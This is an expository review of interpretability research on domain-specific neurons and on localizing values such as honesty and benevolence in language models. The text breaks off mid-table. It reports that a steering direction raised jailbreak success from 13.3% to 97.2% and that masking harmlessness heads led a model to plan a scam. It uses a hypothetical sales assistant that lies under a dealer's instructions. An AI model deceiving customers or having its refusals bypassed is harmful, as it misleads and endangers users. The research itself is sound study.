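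They measured overlap as the number of neurons on both tasks' lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain, which means they shared roughly 23% of their top neurons, and 3.0% for two from different domains, which shared about 6%. Random lists of this length would share about 0.1%, so the domains are far from fully separate. Still, an algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap alone nearly recovered the four domains.

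Pengrui Han and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affect performance. While the model worked on one task, they replaced the activity of the top neurons for a different task with the activity those neurons would have had on the other prompt of the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
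|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning dominates the 25.9-point average, because it supplies about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. Counting the four domains equally gives about 19 points.

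The intervention is also harsher than removing the neurons, because it feeds them activity that points to the wrong answer. In one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, Pengrui Han and colleagues also replaced the neurons' activity with its average. Scores then fell by only 8.0 points in formal reasoning, 1.9 in social reasoning and 0.6 in other domains. The damage was still selective, but the model could do most of the tasks without these neurons.

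The separation is also clearest among the most influential neurons. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Intervening on that many neurons in Qwen2.5-32B lowered scores by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 across them. Lower-ranked neurons evidently contribute to several domains.

In one informal example, Pengrui Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. When they set the physical reasoning neurons to zero instead, it wrote grammatical sentences but reached the wrong conclusions.

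As a baseline, they ran the analysis on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. It got 77% of the language pairs right but only 3 to 9% of the pairs in each reasoning domain. (Guessing would give 25%, but GPT-2 scored lower because it tended to prefer the same answer for both prompts.) Its overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, and only 1.6 times as high without the language tasks, compared with an average of 4.4 times in the large models. This suggests that modules for reasoning appear only in models that can do the reasoning. But GPT-2 is also much smaller and had no instruction training, so the difference in overlap may not be due to ability.

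Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, which alone might make their neurons overlap. To check this, Pengrui Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the wording and meaning of their prompts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the four domains and 0 is chance, the best of these groupings scored 0.39, while grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78. Prompt format could still account for some of the overlap, since seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question.

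### Is interference the cause?

Pengrui Han and colleagues propose interference as the explanation for the modules. Active neurons in a brain use energy, which could favour using only a few for each task, but a language model's loss doesn't penalise activity. They give the example of predicting a word near the end of a detective novel, which may require deduction, guesses about motives and the physics of a bullet's path. If the same neurons represented all of this, the representations could interfere with each other, and learning about motives could damage what the model had learned about bullets. They suggest that the pressure to avoid this interference may be enough on its own to produce modules. They don't test the idea, because all six models had already finished training.

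Experiments on small networks suggest that it isn't enough. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks to compute four unrelated functions of four separate inputs. A tidy solution would give each function its own neurons, but ordinary training mixed them together. Far more solutions mix the functions than keep them apart, and later layers can undo the mixing. The networks separated the functions only when the noise added to each neuron grew with the neuron's activity, or when a penalty had the same effect. For a network with one hidden layer, the noise adds an expected cost of

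σ² Σ W_ki² |h_i|^α

where h_i is the activity of hidden neuron i, W_ki is its weight to output k, σ is the strength of the noise and α determines how fast the noise grows with activity. With α = 0, only the squared weights remain. A rotation of the hidden layer doesn't change their sum, so mixing costs nothing. With α = 1 or 2 and a nonlinear network, separate groups of neurons emerged.

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, likewise found only weak specialization in small networks that learned five arithmetic rules, unless they added a penalty that removed unneeded connections. Even then, the first layer stayed largely shared. All these networks are tiny, and Qian and colleagues looked for separate wiring, which is a stricter test than comparing lists of top neurons. But their networks had to learn four unrelated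 things at once and still didn't form modules.

It would help to watch modules form in a language model. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million weights, from scratch and applied attribution patching at every step for about 165 steps, or roughly 350 million tokens. They used 14 tasks like those Pengrui Han and colleagues used. Their lists contained the top 1% of neurons, and they measured overlap as the fraction of one list that also appeared on the other, so their percentages aren't comparable with the 12.9% and 3.0% above.

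Before the first update, two of the tasks already shared 15.3% of their top neurons, about 3.6 times Li and Li's baseline. Both test whether a noun agrees with the word before it, one with regular plurals ("that boy", "those boys") and the other with irregular ones ("that axis", "those axes"). A version with an adjective before the noun shared only about 3% with either task. An untrained network can't have learned agreement, so the overlap probably arises because similar prompts and answers affect random weights in similar ways. In earlier work on vision, *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2020) found that some units in an image network with randomly permuted weights responded selectively to faces.

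Once training began, the overlap between the two agreement tasks stayed roughly flat for 17 steps. It then rose by 6.7 percentage points in a single step, and by another 15.4 points at step 80, which took it above 50%. A second run had jumps at similar times. But the neurons in the shared group kept changing. Only 165 were in it at both step 24 and step 80, while more than 1,100 joined or left at least three times. The exact size of the jumps is uncertain because the measurements alternated between two slots on odd and even steps, and Li and Li left the resulting artifact in the data.

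Li and Li find that part of the pattern exists before learning, so overlap alone isn't evidence of a learned module. This suggests that untrained copies of the six large models would have been a useful control for Pengrui Han and colleagues. From this early pattern, Li and Li also conclude that interference can't be the origin of the modules, which is too strong. The early pattern consists mostly of two nearly identical grammar tasks using the same neurons, whereas interference is supposed to explain why unlike tasks use different ones. The model also hadn't learned the physical or social tasks, so Li and Li couldn't observe competition between domains.

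One of the two runs contains a hint of interference. As the shared group grew, the tasks' gradients on its neurons began to conflict, and the conflict ended after some neurons dropped out. In the other run, the conflict was much weaker and no large group of neurons dropped out. A better test would follow a model large enough to learn several domains, and Li and Li plan such a test on a model with 2.8 billion weights.

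### Neurons that every task needs

Several studies from 2026 found neurons that matter for every task the researchers tried. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, tested seven open-weight models on three sets of legal questions and on mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. They counted units in both the attention and feed-forward blocks, and listed the top 0.5% for each task. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list had 5,570 neurons, and 2,055 of them were on all seven lists. In Qwen3-8B, 316 of 5,529 were on all seven, and in GPT-OSS-20B none were.

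In four of the models, suppressing one task's neurons often ruined performance on most of the other tasks. When Onami and colleagues suppressed only the neurons that weren't shared between tasks, the damage was mostly confined to the task used to identify those neurons. Some of the scores are hard to interpret, though. GPT-OSS-20B got only 5% of the medical questions right before any intervention and 23% after random neurons were suppressed, so problems with the answer format may have affected the results.

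*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) reports a similar division between common and task-specific neurons across four tasks. In models that handle images and text, *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) found that shared neurons mostly served specific groups of two or three tasks, and these groups nearly always included answering questions about images. The amount and pattern of sharing appear to vary with the model and the tasks.

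The most extreme case is a small group that Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, call keystone neurons. They gave each model four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, code and multilingual problems, and looked for neurons that were highly active on all four. They define neurons broadly, counting every row or column of the attention and feed-forward matrices. By this count Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has more than 1.2 million neurons, and 90 of them were keystone neurons. Switching off those 90 reduced the model's scores on four benchmarks to zero, while switching off 90 random neurons made little difference. Holding the keystone neurons at their average activity also reduced the scores to zero, so the model depends on how their activity varies from token to token.

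A model can score zero on a benchmark and still retain some of what it learned. Qwen3-8B also fell to zero on all four benchmarks, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 15.7 to 19.5 on ordinary web text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's perplexity rose from 11.8 to 522.

Keystone neurons are compatible with the evidence for modules, since a model can have specialised neurons for physics and grammar and still depend on a small set of neurons for both. The two findings can both hold because Ji and colleagues looked for consistently high activity, while Pengrui Han and colleagues looked for differences in activity between two similar prompts. A neuron that is equally active on both prompts scores zero on the second measure, however much the model depends on it. Onami and colleagues' score multiplies a neuron's activity itself by the sensitivity of the answer,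 so a constantly active neuron can rank highly on every task.

Neurons like these could give a developer false positives. Suppressing them would stop the sales assistant from lying, but only because it could no longer give a useful answer. They can also make an edit look more specific than it is. When Ji and colleagues trained only the keystone neurons' weights to classify content as safe or harmful, accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 71.5% to 82.8%. Training all the weights raised it only to 75.7%. But the same method also improved the model's mathematics, so its concept of harm need not be in those neurons.

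### From subjects to values

Two of Pengrui Han and colleagues' 46 tasks concern values directly. In one, the model labels actions, such as letting a colleague take the blame for a shared mistake, as moral or immoral. In the other, it judges whether behaviour such as opening a sibling's package is appropriate. Both count as social reasoning, the domain with the smallest effect. Intervening on social neurons lowered performance on other social tasks by 7.9 points and on tasks in other domains by 2.0. A difference this large would arise about 7% of the time if the domain labels were meaningless. The social averages also cover tasks about emotions, beliefs and goals, so they don't show whether moral judgement has its own neurons.

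Even a clear module for moral judgement might not be what the developer needs. The neurons in this experiment help the model choose between the words "moral" and "immoral", so they are part of a value concept rather than a disposition. To find the disposition, researchers would need pairs of prompts that change what the model itself does. Both prompts could contain the same service record and customer question, with the dealer's instructions differing just enough that the model lies in one and tells the truth in the other.

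Modules for subjects also don't imply a module for a value like honesty, which applies in every subject. The network might have one part for honesty that receives information from all the subject modules. Each subject module might instead contain its own mechanism for honesty, or honesty might depend on neurons that every task uses. Pengrui Han and colleagues' results are compatible with all three possibilities. If each subject had its own mechanism, honesty would be fractured in Kumar and colleagues' sense, and modules would make it harder to localize.

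The language neurons were the most clearly separate of the four groups, which suggests that something a model uses in every subject, such as grammar or the choice of output language, can still be separate. Honesty may be harder to separate than grammar, though, because an honest reply depends on what the model knows about the subject, while the choice between "is" and "are" usually depends on the sentence alone.

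The interference argument may predict a different division. Learning to tell the truth about cars probably helps a model tell the truth about medicines, so the two gradients should mostly agree and there would be little pressure to separate them. Answering truthfully is more likely to conflict with speaking for a dishonest character. If so, the model might use the same neurons for honesty across subjects, but separate mechanisms for writing lies in fiction. This is a guess until someone measures those gradients in a large model.

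Shared neurons make such a mechanism hard to find. If a researcher searched for honesty neurons in each subject and then discarded those that appeared in every subject, as Onami and colleagues did to isolate task-specific neurons, they would discard any general honesty mechanism along with the keystone neurons. A better procedure would compare truthful and untruthful answers within each subject, keep the neurons that recur across subjects, and then discard those that also matter for unrelated contrasts, such as singular versus plural nouns.

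## Searching for particular values: attention heads, neurons and directions

In 2025 and 2026 several research groups searched language models for named values such as honesty, power and benevolence. They examined attention heads, hidden units in feed-forward blocks and directions in the residual stream, and most reported success. But some compared true answers with false ones, while others compared replies that expressed a value with replies that didn't. The choice of examples largely determines whether a search finds a value concept, a disposition or something else.

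### Attention heads

*Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, by Ma, Jiang and colleagues, covers six open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and six qualities: honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, the researchers gave the model questions with finished answers, some with the quality and some without it. They recorded the output of every attention head at the last token, trained a linear probe on each head and ranked the heads by probe accuracy.

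In Qwen3-8B, fewer than 3% of heads scored above 0.8 for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness or coherence. Verbosity and complexity were readable from many more heads, perhaps because they are surface properties of text. Ma and colleagues then masked the best heads for each quality by shrinking their output to a thousandth, and had another model judge whether the new answers still had the quality. The table gives the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that did.

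| Quality | No masking | Random 15% of heads | Best 10% for the quality | Best 15% for the quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 85% | 77% | 71% | 34% |
| Honesty | 61% | 41% | 30% | 14% |
| Coherence | 79% | 69% | 61% | 22% |
| Harmlessness | 44% | 35% | 39% | 20% |
| Complexity | 71% | 68% | 79% | 71% |
| Verbosity | 90% | 92% | 92% | 96% |

For helpfulness, honesty and coherence, the chosen heads clearly matter more than random ones. But 15% is a large share of a model's heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, it is about 154 of 1,024, and masking that many at random already eliminated a third of the honest answers. Helpfulness fell by 14 points with the top 10% masked and by 51 points with the top 15% masked, which would be unexpected if only a few heads were responsible for most of it. The result for harmlessness is less consistent across models. In Yi-1.5-9B, 37% of answers were safe with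 the harmlessness heads masked, compared with 35% with random heads masked.

Masking might also have damaged the models' writing in general. To check, Ma and colleagues measured perplexity on two collections of ordinary text. On one of them, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity was 10.14 whether they masked no heads, the honesty heads or random heads, and the figures were just as constant for the other models they tested. Masking a large group of heads should change perplexity at least slightly, so the masking may not have been active in this test. If so, the test can't rule out general damage.

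The lists for different values also overlap heavily. In Llama-3.1-8B, honesty and harmlessness share 95 of their top heads, compared with about 23 for two random lists. Honesty shares 89 with helpfulness, and masking the heads for any one of these three values affected the other two. Ma and colleagues' mathematical argument for steering several values at once assumes that such lists have few heads in common, but their counts contradict this.

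Inside the shared heads, though, the values mostly have different directions. The difference-in-means directions for honesty and harmlessness are 94 degrees apart on average, and those for helpfulness and harmlessness are 64 degrees apart. Random directions in a space of this size are also nearly at right angles, so the 94-degree angle shows only that honesty and harmlessness don't share a direction. That still suggests a developer could change one without the other by editing directions within heads, but not by removing whole heads.

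The search can also be sensitive to how researchers label the examples. For coherence, Ma and colleagues counted answers rated 0 or 1 out of 4 as negative. When they counted only those rated 0, the new ranking of the heads had a correlation of only 0.24 with the original. Masking the new top heads left 85% of answers coherent, compared with 22% when they masked the original top heads. The ranking for helpfulness was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.81.

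The "honesty" in this study is closer to accuracy. The examples come from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens to an earthworm cut in half. Yi-1.5-9B first answered that both halves would probably survive. When the researchers strengthened its honesty heads, it answered that one half eventually dies. The first answer was probably a mistake rather than a lie. Heads like these might show that the car dealer's sales assistant represents its own statement as false, but not why it makes the statement anyway.

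The harmlessness test comes closer to measuring a disposition, because it tests whether the model refuses harmful requests. Qwen3-8B normally refused to design a lottery scam. It began to plan one when its harmlessness heads were masked, although it also kept repeating the same sentence.

Strengthening the heads had smaller effects than masking them. Honesty rose from 62% to 69% in Yi-1.5-9B and from 61% to 64% in Llama-3.1-8B. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't fully establish causation. They don't compare these gains with those from the best edits at random heads, the control that undermined a similar result in Wang and Veitch's experiment.

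### Schwartz's circle of values

Ma and colleagues chose their six qualities informally. Most other searches use a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who proposed in 1992 that people across cultures share ten basic values. Each value is a broad goal, and the ten fall into four groups.

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to) |
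| Conservation | Conformity (not upsetting others or breaking social rules), tradition (the customs of one's culture or religion), security (safety and stability) |
| Self-enhancement | Power (status and control over people and resources), achievement (personal success by social standards) |
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure) |

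Honesty isn't one of the ten, but Schwartz's surveys treat being honest as part of benevolence.

The theory also arranges the values in a circle. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) explains that neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values are in tension, although a text can express two opposed values at once. Someone who cares about achievement is therefore more likely to care about power than about universalism. If a language model represents values in the same way, each value will overlap with its neighbours, and a search for a part that carries only benevolence will fail.

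### Directions with and without a prompt

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Jongwook Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for two directions for each of the ten values. They gave several models 26,334 questions from real conversations. In one condition, the models had no instructions about values. In the other, a system prompt instructed them to prize a particular value, such as stimulation. For each condition, GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value, and the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from the two sets. They call the directions from the first condition intrinsic and those from the second prompted.

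The two directions for a value partly overlapped. To find out what the intrinsic direction contains apart from the overlap, Jongwook Han and colleagues subtracted its projection onto the prompted one:

v_int⊥ = v_int − [(v_int · v_prompt) / (v_prompt · v_prompt)] v_prompt

What remains is at right angles to the prompted direction. Swapping the two vectors gives the corresponding remainder for the prompted direction.

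They then steered Qwen2.5-7B with each direction while it filled in Schwartz's questionnaire, in which respondents rate how similar they are to each person described. The directions came from English answers, but the researchers also used them on translations of the questionnaire. The table shows the average change in the score for the value they steered toward, on a six-point scale.

| Direction added | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean |
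|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.86 | +1.37 | +2.13 | +2.05 | +1.29 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.49 | +2.71 | +2.46 | +1.95 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.23 | +0.56 | +0.87 | +1.28 | −0.58 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.31 | +0.99 | +1.96 | +1.89 | +1.96 |

A direction from English also works in Korean, so it can't depend only on English words. This fits the evidence that models reuse features across languages. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did much worse. Its intrinsic directions raised the English scores by 0.80 but lowered the Korean ones by 1.61.

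Removing the overlap cut the intrinsic direction's average effect on the questionnaire by nearly three quarters, and the prompted direction's by just over a quarter. When the model answered in its own words, each lost about half. The prompted direction therefore contains something extra, much of which has little to do with any particular value. For each of the ten values, Jongwook Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.48. The researchers then added the average difference to Llama-3.1-8B while giving it harmful requests and a system prompt that encouraged it to comply. On one benchmark, the success rate of these attacks rose from 13.3% to 97.2%.

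A search that uses instructions to bring out a value can find a tendency to follow instructions instead. The sales assistant, for example, lies when the dealer tells it to push for a sale. If the developer compared its replies with and without that instruction, the resulting direction might mostly represent obedience to the dealer. Removing it might stop the lies, but it might also stop the assistant from following legitimate instructions about prices or opening hours.

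The part shared by the intrinsic and prompted directions seems to carry the meaning of the values. For each value, the researchers computed the single axis that best fits both directions, then found the plane that captures the most variation among the ten axes. This plane accounted for 72.5% of it, and within the plane the values formed clusters that match Schwartz's four groups. The axes for the differences between intrinsic and prompted directions didn't form a circle.

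### Neurons and leakage between values

A direction in the residual stream has to come from the components that write to it. Each hidden unit of a feed-forward block writes a fixed output vector, multiplied by the unit's current activity. Researchers can therefore look for units whose output vectors point along a value's direction, and several groups call these value neurons. (*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* uses the same term for units that track expected reward.)

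Jongwook Han and colleagues kept the 15% of units whose output vectors had the largest component in the plane of the intrinsic and prompted directions. They projected each unit's output onto that plane and labelled the unit as shared if the projection lay within 30 degrees of the common axis, and as intrinsic or prompted if it lay within 30 degrees of the corresponding side of the other axis. In Qwen2.5-7B, multiplying the shared units' activity by seven raised questionnaire scores by an average of 1.44 points across the five languages, compared with 0.86 for the prompted units and 0.39 for the intrinsic ones. But when the researchers used an automated method to describe what the selected units respond to, only 5 to 9% had a recognisable connection to values, depending on how many units they kept. Most of the others may do something else and have outputs that happen to point partly along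 the value's direction.

Estimates of how many value neurons a model has also vary widely by method. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) reports that fewer than 0.4% of neurons are related to values, mostly in the middle layers, while Jongwook Han and colleagues started from 15% of neurons. Researchers choose these cut-offs, so they are weak evidence of how compact a value is.

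*Following the Whispers of Values* (2025) uses a measure that separates neurons for one value from neurons for several. It records how often each neuron is active on texts about each of 12 values, rescales the frequencies so that they add up to 1, and computes their entropy:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

A neuron that is active for only one value scores 0, and one that is equally active for all 12 values scores log 12, or about 2.5, so a low score indicates that a neuron is specific to one value. The score is a sensible way to filter out neurons required for every task, but it measures only when a neuron is active and doesn't capture the effect of that activity.

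*Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, by Yonghui Yang, Wang and colleagues, tests whether editing neurons gives more precise control than adding a direction. Their method, NeVA, trains a probe for each value and computes the cosine s between the probe's direction and each hidden unit's output vector. It selects the 3 or 4% of units in the middle layers with the largest cosines, positive or negative, and changes each one's activity m while the model is running:

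m′ = m × (1 + sign(m) × sign(s) × β)

With β = 0.9, a unit that pushes the model toward the value becomes 1.9 times as active, and a unit that pushes against it becomes a tenth as active. In Llama-3-8B, NeVA raised the share of answers that favoured achievement from 6% to 52%. ConVA, a method from *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) that adds a direction to the residual stream, reached 28%.

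These results are weaker evidence for localization than they seem. Each edit changes a unit's contribution by β|m| × sign(s) × its output vector, and this change always points toward the value. The edits therefore add up to a push along the probe's direction, much like ordinary steering. Editing the same number of random units had almost no effect, but this is unsurprising because random output vectors are nearly at right angles to the probe's direction. The comparison doesn't show that the selected units produce the model's usual choices. There is also no natural cutoff for the number of units, since the success rate rose from 33% when 1% were selected to 64% when 5% were.

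Yonghui Yang and colleagues also measured what they call value leakage, the unintended strengthening of other values. Leakage from value i to value j is

(increase in j when steering toward i) / (increase in j when steering toward j)

with decreases counted as zero. Averaged over all pairs, it was 0.673 for ConVA and 0.402 for NeVA. Most of NeVA's leakage stayed within the same Schwartz group, whereas ConVA's spread across all four. Part of the gap may come from the formula. ConVA barely strengthened some values, including power and conformity, even when it steered toward them directly. The ratio for those values has a very small denominator, which makes any leakage look large.

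The scoring may inflate leakage for both methods. In the test, models give advice on dilemmas, such as whether David should help a friend move and miss a weekend away with his partner. A judge model scores an answer as expressing a value only if the answer takes that value's side, not if it weighs the pros and cons. Unedited models usually weigh both sides, so an edit that only made the model more opinionated could raise its scores on several values at once.

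### A place or a position

Even so, every method that these studies tested on several values showed some overlap between the values. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) found directions for four values that come up in debates about climate policy, including social justice and obligations to future generations. They found each direction by comparing a model's activity under prompts to emphasise the value with its activity under neutral prompts. The directions had cosines of 0.70 to 0.85 with one another, so adding the direction for one value would also move the model's activity far along the others.

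They correct for this with a matrix G that lists the overlap between every pair of directions. If w lists how far the developer wants to move the model along each direction, the amounts to add are

α = G⁻¹w

If two directions have an overlap of 0.8, moving the model one unit along the first without moving it along the second requires adding 2.78 units of the first and subtracting 2.22 units of the second. The movement along the second is then 2.78 × 0.8 − 2.22 ≈ 0.

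The overlap did less harm in practice than the geometry suggests. Judges compared answers from Llama-3.2-3B with and without steering. Before the correction, they preferred the steered answer 55.2% of the time on the target value and 49.4% on the others, so steering hardly affected the other values on average. After the correction, they preferred it 56.8% of the time on the target value and 42.9% on the others. The correction mostly made the model emphasise the other values less, which a developer may or may not want.

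Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested Schwartz's circle more directly. They used a version of the theory with 20 values, spaced 18 degrees apart. For each pair of values, they compared the similarity of the two steering directions with the cosine of the angle between the values on the circle. Before comparing them, they subtracted the average of all 20 directions to remove whatever the values have in common, such as a general judgement of good or bad. For directions built by averaging over contrasting examples, the correlation with the theory reached 0.51 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B. Steering with such directions also strengthened compatible values and weakened opposing ones, as the theory predicts.

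The arrangement can also limit how freely a developer combines values. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports that when researchers tried to weaken two opposed values at once, one often fell sharply while the other fell only a little or even rose. When they steered strongly toward universalism and less strongly toward conformity, conformity sometimes fell.

Values in these models therefore look more like positions in a shared space than separate places. A developer can still localize benevolence by finding a direction for it, but has to specify what should stay fixed when the model moves along that direction. Benevolence partly overlaps with universalism, so removing all of benevolence would also weaken universalism. Removing only the part that distinguishes it from universalism would avoid this but leave much of benevolence in place.

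### What a model prizes and what it can voice

A language model could arrange values in a circle without holding any of them. Its training text describes many people who care about both kindness and tolerance, and others who pursue both wealth and status, and the model could learn these patterns just by predicting that text. The circle is therefore good evidence that a model has concepts of values, but weak evidence about the model's dispositions.

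Two results from Abootorabi and colleagues support this reading. First, the circle was weaker after instruction tuning, with the highest correlation falling from 0.51 to 0.33, even though developers train an assistant's dispositions mainly in post-training. Second, steering methods that optimise a direction for its effect on the output changed behaviour about as well as methods that average over examples, but their directions showed almost no sign of the circle. A direction can therefore make a model act on a value without reflecting how that value relates to others.

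Detecting a value and changing it can also require different directions. Pan and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a question involves a value, and found that the probes' directions were nearly at right angles to the directions they used for steering. Steering with the probe directions still worked about as well in their test as steering with the uncorrected alternatives, so their description of the probe directions as causally inert seems too strong. Jongwook Han and colleagues found a smaller gap. Their probes detected values with a score of about 0.95 out of 1, but steering Qwen2.5-7B with the intrinsic probes' directions raised questionnaire scores by 1.72 points, compared with 2.41 for difference-in-means directions.

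Most of the evidence about behaviour comes from questionnaires and advice. A steered model that rates an ambitious person as "like me" may be voicing a character, as it would in a novel. Jongwook Han and colleagues also used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games that counts power-seeking and unethical actions. Steering Qwen2.5-7B toward power with the intrinsic direction raised its power-seeking by 6.6%, and steering it toward benevolence lowered its power-seeking by 3.2%. These results are better evidence about dispositions because the model has to choose actions, but the effects are small and don't show that the model normally relies on the direction.

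The developer of the sales assistant could adapt the intrinsic method to test this. The assistant would answer the customer many times, with the same service record and dealer's instructions each time. The developer would compute a difference-in-means direction from its honest and dishonest replies, remove that direction and see whether the assistant lied more or less often. If the assistant also became worse at explaining honesty or writing a convincing swindler, the direction would probably include its concept of honesty as well as its disposition to be honest.

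## A single scale of good and bad across domains

Benevolence and power may favor different replies, but a model can give only one. The car dealer's sales assistant has to weigh the customer's interests against the dealer's instructions, much as it would have to choose between two proofs or two ways of fixing a program. Because every subject involves weighing options, a general learner that reuses what it learns might acquire one signal for how good an option is and use it everywhere. A developer could find such a signal much more easily than ten overlapping values, so this possibility is the best argument that uniform learning helps localization.

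The signal could also be very compact. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* considers tasks that a model either solves or fails. In such tasks, the probability that the model will succeed given its current state summarizes everything in the residual stream that bears on success. That probability is a single number, so in principle one direction or even one coordinate could encode it.

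But a model can choose well without storing that number. In an idealized learner that balances reward against randomness, the probability π of taking action a in state s satisfies

log π(a | s) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / τ

where Q is roughly the expected reward after that action, V is the value of the state as a whole and τ sets how random the choices are. Suppose τ is 1 and two replies have Q values of 5 and 3. The learner favours the first by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the values were 105 and 103, V would be 100 higher as well, and the learner would favour the first reply by exactly the same factor. Its choices depend only on the difference, so it doesn't need to represent how well things are going overall. Only experiments can show whether language models do.

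### Common currency in the brain

Neuroscientists have long argued about a similar signal in people. They call it a common currency, a single scale on which the brain values options as different as food, money and safety. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) defends a definition that requires the scale to represent how much better one option is than another, not just how the options rank.

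Much of the evidence for a single scale comes from brain scans. Activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, rises with the expected value of many kinds of goods. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) disputes the idea of a common currency but accepts that the same regions respond to different kinds of reward. It describes an experiment in which activity in part of the prefrontal region tracked the rate at which people traded money against attractive faces.

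Sripada also gives a theoretical argument, called "How else?". A brain that stored a separate exchange rate for every pair among 100 goods would need 4,950 rates. A brain with a common scale needs only 100 values, and if one food stops being nourishing, it has to change only one of them. The same argument applies to any learner that trades off many things, including a language model.

The scans might show responses to importance rather than value. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (2017) points out that the strongest earlier studies used only rewards, and bigger rewards also attract more attention. A region that responds to importance would therefore look like one that responds to value, unless the experiment also includes punishments, which are important but bad.

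A different objection comes from the neuroscientists Hayden and Niv, who argue that some learning algorithms produce good choices without calculating values. Their main example is policy gradient methods, a family that developers also use to train language models. After each attempt, the basic version of the method applies the update

new weight = old weight + η × R × (gradient of log π(a | s))

where R is the total reward that followed the action. Actions that led to high rewards become more likely. A learner trained on rock, paper, scissors ends up playing each move a third of the time, and nobody can work out from those probabilities what a move is worth.

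Sripada replies that R is itself a common currency, because it adds up every kind of reward on one scale. R guides learning even if the trained learner never uses it to make decisions. In a person, the currency would be somewhere in the brain whether it was used for learning or for decisions, but a language model's R comes from a reward source outside the network. If the model needs a common currency only during training, a developer who searched the finished weights for it might find only the tendencies it produced.

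Critics also argue that the brain has several decision systems that work on different principles, and that people mostly rely on quick rules of thumb. Sripada answers that the brain may use a common currency to choose which system or rule to use. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since evidence of a separate system no longer counts clearly against it.

### Good, true or agreed with

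*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) looked for a common scale of good and bad in eight open-weight models. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-14B and 175 statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The model answered A to support a statement or B to oppose it. Lu and colleagues recorded its activity at the last token before the answer and computed the first principal component, the direction along which activity varied most across statements. In layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation and had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's decisions.

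This result follows partly from the design. Lu and colleagues selected statements so that the model supported about half of them, and they measured its activity just before it wrote A or B, so the largest difference in that activity was likely to concern the answer. Changing the format gives better evidence. When the model rated statements from 0 to 9 instead, the first component had a similarity of 0.76 with the original one. Adding the original direction to the model's activity also made it judge news headlines as more positive, although the headlines contained nothing to support or oppose.

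The researchers then had the model judge statements about the alphabet, such as whether "a" comes before "b", and computed a first component for that task. The model's activity gave nearly the same scores on this component as on the earlier one, with a correlation of 0.995. Lu and colleagues conclude that models represent "what is good" and "what is true" on a shared dimension, which they call the valence-assent axis. Valence means how positive or negative something is, and assent means agreement.

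The two directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.64, which corresponds to an angle of about 50 degrees, even though their scores on the alphabet statements have a correlation of 0.995. The correlation can be this high because the statements form two clusters, those the model classifies as right and those it classifies as wrong. Any direction that separates the clusters widely gives one of them high scores and the other low scores, so quite different directions can produce nearly the same scores. A similarity of 0.64 is still far higher than chance would produce in a space of thousands of dimensions, so the two directions do partly overlap.

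The axis also doesn't measure truth directly. The table compares how well it predicted each model's own answers about the alphabet with how well it predicted the correct answers. Each score is an AUROC, the chance that the axis ranks a random "right" case above a random "wrong" one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Similarity of the two directions | Predicting the model's answers | Predicting the correct answers | Model's accuracy |
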